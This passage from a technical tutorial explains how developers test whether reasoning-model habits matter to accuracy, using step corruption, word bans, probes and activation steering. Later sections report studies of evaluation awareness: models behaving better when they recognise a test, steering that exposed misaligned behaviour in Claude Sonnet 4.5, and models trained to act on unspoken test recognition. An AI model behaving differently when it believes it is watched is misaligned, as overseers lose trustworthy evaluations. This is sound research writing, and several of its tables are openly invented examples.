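The developer can change a step instead of deleting it and see whether the model follows the mistake, as Jia and Mu did. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-OSS-20B on additions of two three-digit numbers. They changed one digit in a written step, and the next number the model wrote matched the altered step in 39.3% of cases on average. Even when the model only had to copy out the final sum, it gave its original answer about half the time, so it must have had another way of getting that answer.

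The researchers then let the model keep writing after the mistake and labelled 60 of the responses by hand. In 73.3%, the model pointed out the error and corrected it. In another 10%, it added an unnecessary step that made the mistake look intended and led back to the right answer.

These responses are hard to interpret. A model that corrects a wrong intermediate result may have corrected the error because it was relying on that result. A corruption test that scores only the final answer would count the step as having no effect.

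### Why a null result can mislead

If accuracy stays the same, the model may still be doing what the block was meant to prevent. Wang, Feng and colleagues describe an example where Qwen3-32B, with the reflection words banned, still discarded a false solution to an equation and checked its final answer, though its reasoning was shorter and repeated fewer checks. In this case the ban shows that the model can do without the words, and perhaps without some of the repetition.

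Other models use different words. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B writes "wait" only 0.2 times per thousand tokens, compared with 98.3 times for "but" and 28.1 for "perhaps". Banning "wait" would hardly affect this model. Kou and colleagues also studied 18 models that hardly ever used "wait" before reinforcement learning. After training, their accuracy had risen by a median of 42.9 points, and 17 of the 18 still hardly used the word. A model can therefore learn to reason well without "wait", though one that learned with it may have come to depend on it.

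A single word can also have more than one use. *Oops, Wait* (2026) sorts uses of "wait" by whether they come before or after a jump in the probability of the answer. The model is usually still exploring the problem before the jump, and double-checking or restating its result after it. Banning the word removes both kinds of use, so a gain from dropping needless checks could hide a loss from exploring less.

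Easy tasks can hide a model's dependence on reasoning, as Jia and Mu's results suggested. Basu and Chakraborty wrote some reviews with a single clear cue and others with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. For Claude Opus, necessity was 3% with a single cue and 35% with conflicting ones.

If a model works out a result in step 3 and again in step 5, deleting either step leaves the answer unchanged, but deleting both might change it. Basu and Chakraborty try to rule out this kind of redundancy for GPT-5.4. They argue that if a model has k independent routes to an answer, deleting a step should change the answer at most 1/k of the time. Deleting a step changed GPT-5.4's answer 0.1% of the time, so they conclude that it would need at least 1,000 routes, which is implausible. But their formula gives an upper limit on the number of routes, not a lower one. Even with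 two routes, the rate could be zero, because one route always remains after the deletion. The developer can test for redundancy by deleting steps in groups, such as every step that mentions a given result.

Finally, the model may work differently when someone interferes with its text. Kang and colleagues tested this by controlling attention, which is how a model draws on earlier tokens. They recorded the attention patterns from ordinary additions and forced the model to use them on additions with an altered step. For one of the steps, the model followed the altered number in 73.3% of cases, compared with 21.1% when it was free to shift its attention. Attention patterns from other altered additions gave only 14.7%, so forcing a pattern on the model doesn't by itself explain the increase. The model seems to have relied on this step in normal use and stopped relying on it when the number looked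 wrong. A test that only altered the number would have greatly underestimated how much the step mattered.

Unfamiliar text can also lower accuracy. When Lanham and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with rows of dots, accuracy on some tasks fell slightly below the level with no reasoning at all, perhaps because the model had never seen such text in training. Similarly, a model that can't write "but" or "now" may do worse because its sentences have become awkward rather than because it has stopped checking its work.

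### Controls that make the result easier to interpret

To measure how awkward sentences alone affect accuracy, the developer can ban neutral words that the model uses about as often as the reflection words and in similar positions. The load is then the accuracy with the neutral words banned minus the accuracy with the reflection words banned.

The token limit should be the same in every condition and high enough for nearly all responses to finish. A second set of tests at the limit the product will use is also worthwhile. If the ban makes responses shorter, the developer also needs a comparison at equal length to tell whether accuracy fell because of the missing words or because the model did less reasoning.

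The developer should also report results for easy and hard problems separately. According to *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026), models write more thinking tokens on harder problems, where they would make more errors anyway. Ding and colleagues' finding that wrong answers contain twice as many thinking tokens as right ones therefore does not by itself show that reflection causes errors. Comparing accuracy on the same problems with and without the ban controls for difficulty.

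Here is an invented example with all three controls. A developer has 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard mathematics problems, sorted by how often the model solved them in an earlier batch of runs. The table gives accuracy with limits of 8,000 and 32,000 tokens:

| | Easy, 8,000 | Easy, 32,000 | Hard, 8,000 | Hard, 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 94% | 95% | 40% | 62% |
| Neutral words banned | 93% | 94% | 38% | 59% |
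| Reflection words banned | 93% | 94% | 44% | 52% |

On easy problems, the load is zero at both limits, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. On hard problems with the higher limit, accuracy falls by 10 points. The load is 59 − 52 = 7 of those points, with a standard error of about 1.6, and the other 3 come from banning common words of any kind. With the lower limit, the load on hard problems is 38 − 44 = −6 points, because the reflection ban lets more responses finish in time. If the developer had mixed all the problems together, used the lower limit and skipped the neutral ban, they would have seen accuracy rise from 67% to 68.5%, and reflection would have looked slightly harmful.

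On hard problems with the higher limit, the reflection ban also shortened the average response from 14,000 tokens to 9,000. The developer therefore reruns the model with the neutral ban, stops each response at the length it reached under the reflection ban, and asks for an answer. Accuracy is 54%. Of the 7 points, 5 seem to come from the shorter reasoning and 2 from the missing words, a difference little larger than noise. But stopping a response partway is more disruptive than letting it end naturally, so this comparison may understate how much the words matter.

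The developer also needs to know how much rechecking the ban removed, which means labelling responses for whether the model rechecked its work. People should do at least some of the labelling, since Kou and colleagues found that a language-model judge's labels can show the opposite trend from human labels. Suppose people read 100 responses to hard problems from each condition and find rechecking in 80 under the neutral ban and 45 under the reflection ban. More than half of the rechecking remained, so training that removed all of it could lower accuracy by more than 7 points. The drop could also be smaller, because the model might learn a shorter way of checking during training, which it has no chance to do under a sudden ban.

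## Using probes to find out when the behaviour helps

Banning a behaviour everywhere measures its average effect, which can hide that it helps in some places and harms in others. When Li and colleagues stopped a model from switching between Chinese and English, its accuracy fell on one set of mathematics problems and rose on another. A developer who knew which switches helped could train away only the others. One way to look for a difference between the helpful switches and the others is to use a probe, a small classifier that predicts something about the behaviour from the model's activations.

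### How a linear probe works

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model's activations differ between hedges on wrong answers and hedges on right ones. They run the model on several thousand questions and save the activations at one layer just before each hedge. They label a hedge 1 if the answer was wrong and 0 if it was right, then fit a classifier:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w has one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and p is the predicted probability that the label is 1. Fitting means choosing w and b so that p is high for examples labelled 1 and low for the others. Real layers have thousands of activations, but if one had only two, 2 and −1, with weights of 0.8 and 0.5 and a b of −0.3, the weighted sum plus b would be 0.8 and p would be 0.69.

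The developer then tests the probe on examples it was not fitted to. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does this in a typical way, fitting a separate classifier for each layer on 80% of the examples and testing it on the other 20%. All the examples from one problem should go into the same part of the split, or the probe can score well just by recognising the problem.

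High probe accuracy means that the information is present in the activations when the behaviour occurs. Low accuracy may mean that the information is absent, or that it is present in a form a linear classifier can't find. Neither result shows whether the model uses the information.

### What it costs to reason in one language

Li and colleagues mainly studied QwQ-32B-Preview, which switched languages in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese versions of MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. It often switched to English for a technical term or a stock phrase such as "wait a minute". It sometimes changed language completely when it was stuck, but often still failed to solve the problem. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 points when it could write only Chinese, a drop that would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0017).

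Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, measured language mixing in 15 languages. Models mixed languages most when the prompt was in neither English nor Chinese, and more on harder problems. The researchers then restricted three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 to reasoning in particular scripts while solving logic puzzles in six languages. With Hindi prompts, restricting the models to Latin script raised accuracy by 44% to 115% in relative terms, while restricting them to Hindi script gave the lowest accuracy. Arabic and Japanese followed the same pattern. With English, French and Chinese prompts, the models were about as accurate in the native script as with no restriction, and less accurate in another script.

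Allowing both Latin and Chinese script was no better than allowing only one of them. For a Hindi prompt, the benefit therefore seems to come from reasoning in a language the model handles well, not from mixing languages. A developer could probably remove the mixing for Hindi prompts without losing accuracy by having the model reason entirely in English, but a Hindi-speaking user might then be unable to follow the reasoning.

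Restricting the model to Chinese on Chinese prompts lowered the score by 5.6 points in one of the two studies and hardly at all in the other. The studies used different tasks and models. Li and colleagues also found that a distilled R1 model of the same size as QwQ switched languages on only 21% of the Chinese mathematics problems, so a restriction may have had much less switching to remove.

DeepSeek-AI discouraged language switching by adding the share of words in the target language to the reward. If a right answer earns 1 point, a response with one word in ten in another language loses 0.1 points. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a test of this term's effect, in which DeepSeek-AI trained a distilled 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The language of the reasoning stayed consistent with the term and gradually became more mixed without it. The term slightly lowered coding scores, but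 DeepSeek-AI accepted this because people find the result more readable.

Both models went through reinforcement learning, so this comparison closely matches the definition of load. It suggests a small load for coding and little or none for mathematics. Li and colleagues overstate the result when they cite it as evidence that discouraging the habit made DeepSeek-R1 less accurate. The test used a much smaller model, and only the coding scores fell.

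A language reward can also fail to remove language mixing. Wang, Lange and colleagues still found it in DeepSeek-R1. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes models trained with a cruder reward, based on a single judgement of the whole response's language. One of them apparently learned to insert just enough of the target language to pass, but still reasoned partly in English and Chinese.

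### Predicting which switches help

To find out when switching languages helps, Li and colleagues blocked a single switch the model was about to make, or forced one where both languages were likely, and compared the final answers with and without the switch. They called a switch "beneficial" if only the answer with it was right, "harmful" if only the answer without it was right, and "neutral" otherwise.

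| | Beneficial | Neutral | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (12,095 switches) | 10.5% | 78.7% | 10.8% |
| College entrance problems (2,670 switches) | 14.3% | 75.7% | 10.0% |

Blocking a switch usually made no difference to whether the answer was right. But the block applied to a single token, so the model could still switch a few words later. Some of the "neutral" switches may therefore have been useful ones that were only delayed.

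The beneficial and harmful labels are also uncertain. Changing any word can alter the rest of a long chain of thought. If that were all a language switch did, it would correct wrong answers about as often as it made correct answers wrong, and the MATH500 figures fit this pattern. A good control would force a different word in the same language at the same position and count how often the answer changes.

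But if the labels were pure chance, no probe could predict them on new problems. Li and colleagues trained one on activations from five of the model's layers. The probe is a small three-layer neural network rather than a linear one, and it also receives three other inputs: whether the switch is the model's own, which direction it goes in, and how evenly the model is divided between the two languages. While the model writes, the probe blocks switches it rates as likely to be harmful and forces those it rates as likely to be beneficial.

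Over five random splits of the problems, probe-guided switching raised accuracy by an average of 1.62 points on MATH500 and 2.92 points on the college entrance problems, compared with leaving the model alone. On the entrance problems, where banning English altogether had helped, 66.8% of the probe's interventions promoted English. This suggests English was useful in some places, even though the model used it badly overall.

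These gains are small in absolute terms. Each test used a fifth of the problems, about 100 from MATH500 and 24 from the entrance examination, so the average gains come to 1.6 problems on MATH500 and less than one on the examination. Li and colleagues also scored the probe's decisions directly, adding a point for each good intervention and subtracting a point for each bad one. The average on the entrance problems was 0.00014 per position, practically zero, so better-chosen switches probably don't explain the gain there. The MATH500 average was more clearly positive, at 0.0056, or about one net good decision per 180 positions.

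*Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) gives some independent support for the idea that the timing of a language switch matters. It reports that the amount of switching had no significant effect on accuracy, but that erratic switching was associated with worse results. This is only a correlation, and a model may switch more erratically because it is already failing.

### Reasoning that continues after the answer is readable

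Probes can also help show whether long reasoning is idle. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues from the interpretability company Goodfire and Harvard University looked for the point at which a model's final answer can be read from its activations. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions. Ordinary linear probes did little better than chance, so they used attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token of the reasoning so far and classify the weighted combination.

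Boppana and colleagues compared the probe with a monitor that read the same part of the reasoning and identified the answer, if any, that the text had reached. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU knowledge test, the probe could often predict R1's answer from the start, long before the monitor could. They call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps deliberating in writing without revealing an answer it is already confident in.

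The measure was the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose during the reasoning. A value near zero means the two rose at about the same rate. For R1 it was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux but 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of much harder science questions. The difference between the two benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227. Smaller models also needed more reasoning before their answers became readable, even on MMLU-Redux, which fits the idea that what matters is how hard the question is for the particular model.

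A model's answer can still change after a probe can read it. When the researchers stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's answer, they saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the accuracy. At that rate, a model that scores 90% would lose 2.7 points. Some of that loss may come from the probe's own mistakes, but it would be wrong to call all the later reasoning useless.

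Boppana and colleagues also tested whether visible changes of mind, such as backtracking or a sudden realisation, match internal ones. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux responses, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. These responses had 0.020 changes of mind per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. The abstract says changes of mind occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large internal shifts, which greatly overstates a rate only a little over twice as high. Difficulty may explain part of the difference, because a hard question could both lower the probe's confidence and make the model reconsider more often.

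The match was worse for individual steps. On MMLU-Redux, R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's prediction as at other times, but this didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond. With GPT-OSS, the written change tended to come before the internal one. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers defined a shift and how many steps they allowed. A developer therefore can't use this method to decide that a particular "wait" is just for show.

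Such probes may not detect a decision. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that, after only four tokens of reasoning, a probe could predict whether a model would solve a mathematics problem, with an AUROC of 0.84. The probe did better on easy problems, and it may partly have been detecting how easy the problem was.

The probe may instead be detecting the word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before the model first named a wrong candidate, a probe identified that candidate in 96.6% of cases. A probe for the eventual answer, trained at the same positions, was right in only 22.1% of cases, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. But when they tested a different model on MMLU questions with an attention-based probe, the final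 answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. That setting is closer to Boppana and colleagues' experiment, so the result gives their interpretation some support. Because Han and colleagues changed the model, task and probe together, a developer would need to repeat the check on their own model.

### Checking what the probe has learned

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may score well because it has memorised its examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. They call the difference in accuracy selectivity:

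selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network's high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could learn almost any labels. Li and colleagues' probe is also a small neural network, so a control task would be worthwhile there too.

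The control has to suit the problem. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a fixed random label makes an unnatural task, since a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. In reasoning, a probe is more likely to use position as a shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for this by shuffling the real labels among examples from the same position in the chain. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat these controls by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, so they had learned more than position. For language switching, a developer could shuffle the labels among switches in the same direction and at a similar point in the response.

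Control tasks don't protect against bad labels. Jia and Mu trained a probe to predict whether a model would ignore a planted error, correct it or follow it. They first labelled the responses partly by keywords such as "wait", and the probe reached 99.9% accuracy. But some of the planted errors contained those keywords, so the probe could do well by detecting which kind of error had been planted. When a language model judged the responses instead, the same kind of probe on the same activations reached 75.0%.

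### Removing the information and testing again

Even a selective probe with good labels shows only that the information is there. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a model uses it by removing it. They trained a linear probe, deleted from the activations whatever the probe relied on, and trained another on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common label. For a yes/no label, each round amounts to:

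new h = h − ((w·h) ÷ |w|²) × w

Removing the direction w sets the weighted sum w·h to zero for every example and leaves the part of h at right angles to w unchanged. The researchers then ran the rest of the model on the altered activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, since any large change to the activations can do damage.

They applied this to the final layer of BERT, a model that predicts words from their context. Before any removal, it predicted about 94% of words correctly. The load in the last column is the accuracy with random directions removed minus the accuracy with the information removed:

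| Information | Probe accuracy | Random directions removed | Information removed | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 12.3% | 7.1% | 5.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 56.5% | 12.3% | 44.2 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% | 27.7 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 92.6% | 83.1% | 9.4 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% | −0.5 |
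| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 93.9% | 94.3% | −0.5 |

Probes found the start and end of phrases fairly well, but removing that information did no harm. Across the six kinds of information, probe accuracy barely correlated with importance, though six is too few to establish much.

The control also matters for the first row, where removing grammatical relations lowered the score by 87 points. Elazar and colleagues conclude from this drop that grammatical relations are important, but removing them meant deleting 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting as many at random lowered the score nearly as much.

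Information about where phrases start and end did not help BERT in the table's setting, where it could see the word it had to predict. The information was slightly useful when the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training. Removing the start and end information then lowered accuracy by 0.6 and 1.1 points more than the control did.

A null result may also depend on where and how the researchers removed the information. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find.

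For language switching, a developer could remove the information that predicts whether a switch will help, then let the model reason freely. If the model still switches as often but in less useful places, and its accuracy falls more than when the developer removes random directions instead, it was probably using that information to time its switches. Directional ablation, by contrast, targets the internal cause of the behaviour itself.

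### Evidence that the load depends on context

To show that a behaviour helps in some contexts and does nothing in others, the developer needs to measure how much the model's performance depends on it in each context separately. A probe can sort the cases into these two groups, but the developer has to block the behaviour to check whether the probe sorted them correctly.

In an invented example, a developer trains a probe on one set of problems and uses it to score a model's language switches on new ones. It predicts that a fifth of the switches will help. The developer takes 2,000 switches from this group and 2,000 from the rest, each from a different problem. They run each problem once with switching blocked from that point on, and once with a control that leaves switching alone but bans an equally common word:

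| | Control | Switching blocked | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe predicts a benefit | 74% | 66% | 8 points |
| Probe predicts no benefit | 85% | 85% | 0 points |

If the block changes whether the answer is right in 16% of the first group and 10% of the second, the margins of error are about 1.7 and 1.4 points. The developer had decided in advance that a loss of 2 points would matter, so switching is load-bearing in the first group, and the result for the second group rules out a loss that large. Averaged over all switches, the loss would be only 1.6 points, which a smaller test could easily miss.

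If the load had been about 3 points in both groups, the behaviour would still have been load-bearing, but the probe would not have helped find out where. The developer should also try sorting the same switches by something simpler, such as the language of the prompt or the difficulty of the problem. If that separates the two groups equally well, the developer doesn't need a probe.

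## Ablating or steering the internal cause

A developer can also intervene on the cause of a behaviour inside the model. They look for a direction in the model's activations that correlates with the behaviour, remove or strengthen it while the model runs, and measure what else changes. The weights stay the same, so the change is easy to undo. By contrast, banning a habit's words leaves its cause in place, and a probe shows only that the model holds some piece of information.

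### Finding and changing a direction

Suppose the habit is restating the question before answering. The developer writes pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they invite the habit, such as "Restate the question, then answer" and "Answer directly", each followed by the same question. They save the activations at one layer just before the answer begins and average them over each group. The direction v is the difference between the averages, scaled to a length of 1:

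v = (mean with restating − mean without) ÷ |mean with restating − mean without|

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used this method with only 16 pairs of prompts to find a direction that corresponds to being tested.

The projection h·v measures how much of the direction is present in a set of activations h. The developer can set that amount to a target t, or add a fixed amount s whatever the starting value:

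replacement: new h = h + (t − h·v) × v

steering: new h = h + s × v

Directional ablation usually means replacement with t = 0, which is the same calculation as one round of amnesic probing.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (5, 3) with restating and (2, −1) without. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v is (0.6, 0.8). On a new prompt the activations are (4, 2), so the projection is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.0. Ablation subtracts 4.0 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (1.6, −1.2), which has a projection of zero. Steering with s = −5 gives (1, −2), which has a projection of −1.

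Ablation has little effect on prompts where the habit was already weak, but steering shifts the projection by the same amount on every prompt. Examples without restating have an average projection of 0.4. Steering lowers that to −4.6, far below any of the examples, and the model may then behave oddly for reasons unrelated to restating.

A projection of zero doesn't always mean that the habit is absent. In this example, zero is close to the average without restating, but if the averages with and without restating had been 45 and 40, zero would have been very unusual. Setting t to the average without restating, 40 in that case, would be a gentler test. If accuracy falls when t is set to zero but not when it is set to that average, the loss probably comes from the unusual value.

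### Controls

As in amnesic probing, the load is the outcome after changing a control direction minus the outcome after changing the behaviour's own direction. The simplest control is again a random direction. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along a direction that separates tests from ordinary use. This changed the results on three tasks, while steering with random vectors of the same size changed none of them.

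When the developer removes a direction instead of adding one, the control should move the activations as far as the real ablation does. Removing a random direction changes almost nothing, because in a layer with 5,000 activations the projection on it is typically only about a seventieth of the activations' length.

A random direction may be too easy a control, because the model may hardly use it. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) cites work by Read and colleagues in which vectors for unrelated concepts matched the effect of vectors designed to suppress awareness of testing. A developer who had compared the designed vectors only with random ones might have attributed the whole effect to awareness. It is better to add a second control, built the same way as the real direction but from prompts that differ in something irrelevant, such as whether they mention tea or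 coffee.

Unrelated tasks can reveal whether an intervention affects the model's answers in general, but easy tasks alone can make the effect look more specific than it is. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added a concept to a model's activations during one turn of a conversation, then asked in the next turn whether anyone had injected a concept. When the model had a document explaining how a model might detect this, the injection raised the probability of "yes" by 39.1 points, but moved it by less than 0.2 points on plain factual questions. On questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability moved by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts it moved more on these questions than on the one about injection.

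Several strengths are also necessary, because strong steering can damage everything at once. Heidari and colleagues report that Qwen3-32B returned empty responses at some combinations of layer and strength. In the invented results below, a developer steers a model away from restating and tests it on 4,000 word problems. The last column is a spelling test, which should not depend on restating:

| Strength | Restates the question | Word problems | Word problems, control direction | Spelling |
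|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 82% | 82% | 97% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 81% | 82% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 77% | 81% | 97% |
| 1 | 3% | 61% | 74% | 80% |

At a strength of 0.5, the habit is nearly gone, spelling is unaffected and the load is 81 − 77 = 4 points, with a margin of error of a little over 1 point. This result is the one to use, because at full strength spelling falls by 17 points and the developer can't tell how much of the apparent 13-point load comes from the loss of restating and how much from general damage.

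### Refusing requests and reporting internal states

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, reports a case where suppressing one behaviour brought out another. The researchers added concept directions, such as one for bread, to Gemma3-27B's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model detected 10.8% of the injections, with no false alarms. After the researchers suppressed the model's refusal mechanism, it detected 63.8%, and the false alarm rate rose to 7.3%. The share of trials in which it also named the right concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. A random direction of matched size gave no improvement at most settings, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation.

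The refusal mechanism hindered the detection of injections but was load-bearing for avoiding false alarms. The paper's abstract understates the second effect by describing the increase in false alarms as not meaningful. Half of the trials contained an injection, and at that rate about 90% of the altered model's "yes" answers would be right. If only one trial in 100 contained an injection, about 8% would be right.

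The size of the gain also depends on the settings. The researchers made the comparison at injection strength 2 because the altered model became incoherent at higher strengths. At strength 4, the unaltered model detected about 39% of injections with no false alarms. Across five models, the largest gain in detections minus false alarms from many settings ranged from 14.6 to 58.2 points. The average gain at strength 2 ranged from almost nothing to 32.9 points.

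The researchers suggest that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that this denial suppresses accurate reports. To test this, they fine-tuned the five models to say they have some functional counterpart of internal states. Detection improved in all five at a strength of 2. Training the models to sound emotional instead caused many more false alarms, so a more expressive style doesn't explain the improvement.

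The paper also cites evidence of a conflict in the other direction. Rivera and Africa (2026) trained models to detect injections with up to 95.5% accuracy and found that the training weakened refusals. A developer who trains a model to report on its internal states, or changes how it refuses, should therefore test both behaviours.

Comparing directions would not have revealed this link, because the main direction separating detected from undetected concepts is almost at right angles to the refusal direction (cosine similarity −0.09). Two behaviours can affect each other without sharing a direction, for example if one controls whether the model expresses the other.

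Methods other than suppressing refusals can also make self-reports more accurate. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, the explanatory document alone raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 points. The same document made a Llama model less accurate, so the gain may not carry over to other models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that adding a single trained vector to Gemma3-27B raised detection by 74.7 points on new concepts, with no false alarms. It may therefore be possible to improve self-reports while keeping refusals intact, though Rivera and Africa's result is a good reason to check.

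The experiments on Gemma3-27B also show why the replacement value matters. The researchers found "gate" features, patterns in the model's activations that are active by default and make it more likely to answer "No". Injecting a concept makes them less active. When the researchers reset the most important gates to the values they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Setting the gates to zero would have made them even less active, and would probably have left detection unchanged or raised it. A developer who only tried setting them to zero might have concluded that the gates did not matter.

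### Evaluation awareness in the representation and in the words

Models sometimes recognise that a prompt is a test and say so in their reasoning. OpenAI reports that this recognition, known as evaluation awareness, has affected the results of alignment evaluations. A developer may want to train away remarks such as "this is probably a test", but a model's good behaviour in the test might depend on the remark or on the recognition behind it.

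*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic's researchers tried to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested. They steered against some of the features that had become more prominent during alignment training, many of which related to fake, fictional or suspicious content. This greatly reduced how often the model mentioned being in a test, but increased misaligned behaviour. Anthropic later found that similar steering had little effect on misaligned behaviour in Claude Opus 4.5.

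In Sonnet 4.5, the features appear to have been load-bearing for the test score, but damping them would not necessarily make the model behave worse for real users. If the model behaves well only when it recognises a test, it was already behaving worse in ordinary use, and the steering revealed this. To find out whether awareness also supports good behaviour in deployment, the developer has to repeat the intervention on ordinary conversations.

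Other researchers have removed a model's remarks about being tested without intervening on its recognition of tests. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to use type hints, labels for the kind of data a program handles, more often in tests than in ordinary use. They then resampled the reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. The gap in type-hint use between tests and ordinary use was still 7.0 points in their main model and 65.3 points in a smaller one. Probes could still distinguish tests from ordinary use, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.71.

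The models could therefore act on their recognition of a test without mentioning it. The load of the words is the gap before the removal minus the gap after it, not the remaining gap alone. These models were deliberately trained to have the habit, so they may express it differently from a model that picked it up by accident.

*Measuring non verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval* reports on similar models, which by default mentioned nearly all of their eval awareness. When the researcher told them to answer immediately without reasoning, they still used type hints more often in tests. The behaviour seems able to occur without the model mentioning its awareness when it has no room to do so, even if the two normally occur together.

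Removing a sentence from a model's reasoning may also fail to remove the idea it expresses. Zhuang and Aranguri cut Qwen3-32B's reasoning just before a remark about testing and let the model continue. In 66% of the continuations, it made the same kind of remark again, often within a sentence. They therefore drew no conclusion about whether the remark affected the model's behaviour. They cite a different result from Aranguri and Bloom (2026), who found that the sentence itself drove the change in behaviour in Kimi K2.5, another open model.

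To find out whether the load is in the representation or the words, a developer needs to intervene on both. Damping the representation usually removes the remarks as well, so a fall in the score could come from either. The developer can separate the two by putting the original remarks back while the representation is still damped. In these invented results, the score is the share of test scenarios in which the model behaves well, and the controls remove neutral sentences and steer along an unrelated direction:

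| Controls | Remarks removed | Representation damped | Damped, remarks put back | Where the load is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 70% | 71% | Representation |
| 90% | 71% | 70% | 88% | Words |
| 90% | 80% | 70% | 80% | Both |
| 90% | 89% | 90% | 89% | Neither |

The published results fall in different rows. The remarks mattered in Kimi K2.5, but Montoya and colleagues' models did not need them. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports a result closer to the third row, in a model trained to respond to tests. Steering the model's recognition of its situation changed its behaviour without a matching rise in remarks, but when the model did make the remarks, they reinforced the change. Anthropic's result could fit any of the first three rows, because the remarks and the good behaviour declined together.

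A developer could also train the model to signal when it believes it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes training a model to do this by adding a special marker to its final answer, without discussing the marker in its reasoning. The developer could then remove the model's remarks about being tested and check whether the marker still appears. However, the marker is itself a trained behaviour, so an intervention could suppress it and leave the recognition intact.

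### Why evaluation awareness is not one thing

Nayan and colleagues compared six measures related to evaluation awareness across 37 open models. The measures included how well a model could tell tests from ordinary conversations, how well a probe could make the same distinction from the model's activations, and how much the model's safety behaviour changed with the framing of a request. Only one of the 15 pairwise correlations was significant. Models that were better at recognising tests were less swayed by the framing of harmful requests (ρ = −0.79).

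This is good evidence against a single strong trait, but it doesn't show that the other measures are unrelated. Each correlation used only 32 to 36 models, so it had to exceed about 0.34 to be significant, and the analysis could easily have missed moderate links.

Part of what looks like awareness of being tested is sensitivity to format. One Gemma model distinguished tests from ordinary conversations with an AUROC of 0.676, but its score fell to 0.508, about chance, on a dataset that separated a prompt's format from its purpose. A developer who ablates a direction built by contrasting multiple-choice questions with casual chats might therefore remove the model's representation of multiple-choice questions rather than its awareness of being tested.

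Even a model's genuine remarks about being tested can have different effects. Zhuang and Aranguri separated remarks that the user was testing the model's abilities from remarks that the user was testing its safety. On harmful requests, Qwen3-32B refused 43% of the time after remarks about abilities, 80% after remarks about safety and 35% when it made no remark about testing.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 responses contain a remark, 100 about abilities and 100 about safety, and responses without remarks have the usual 35% refusal rate. An intervention that removes all the remarks about abilities leads the model to refuse about 8 fewer requests, while one that removes all the remarks about safety leads it to refuse about 45 fewer. Both interventions halve the number of remarks, so a developer who tracked only the total would see no difference between them.

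The example assumes that the remarks cause the refusals, which is uncertain. Zhuang and Aranguri inserted each kind of remark into reasoning that had contained neither. In their results section, they report that remarks about safety testing increased compliance, but in their discussion they imply that these remarks increased refusals. The kind of remark seems to matter, but the direction of the effect is unclear.

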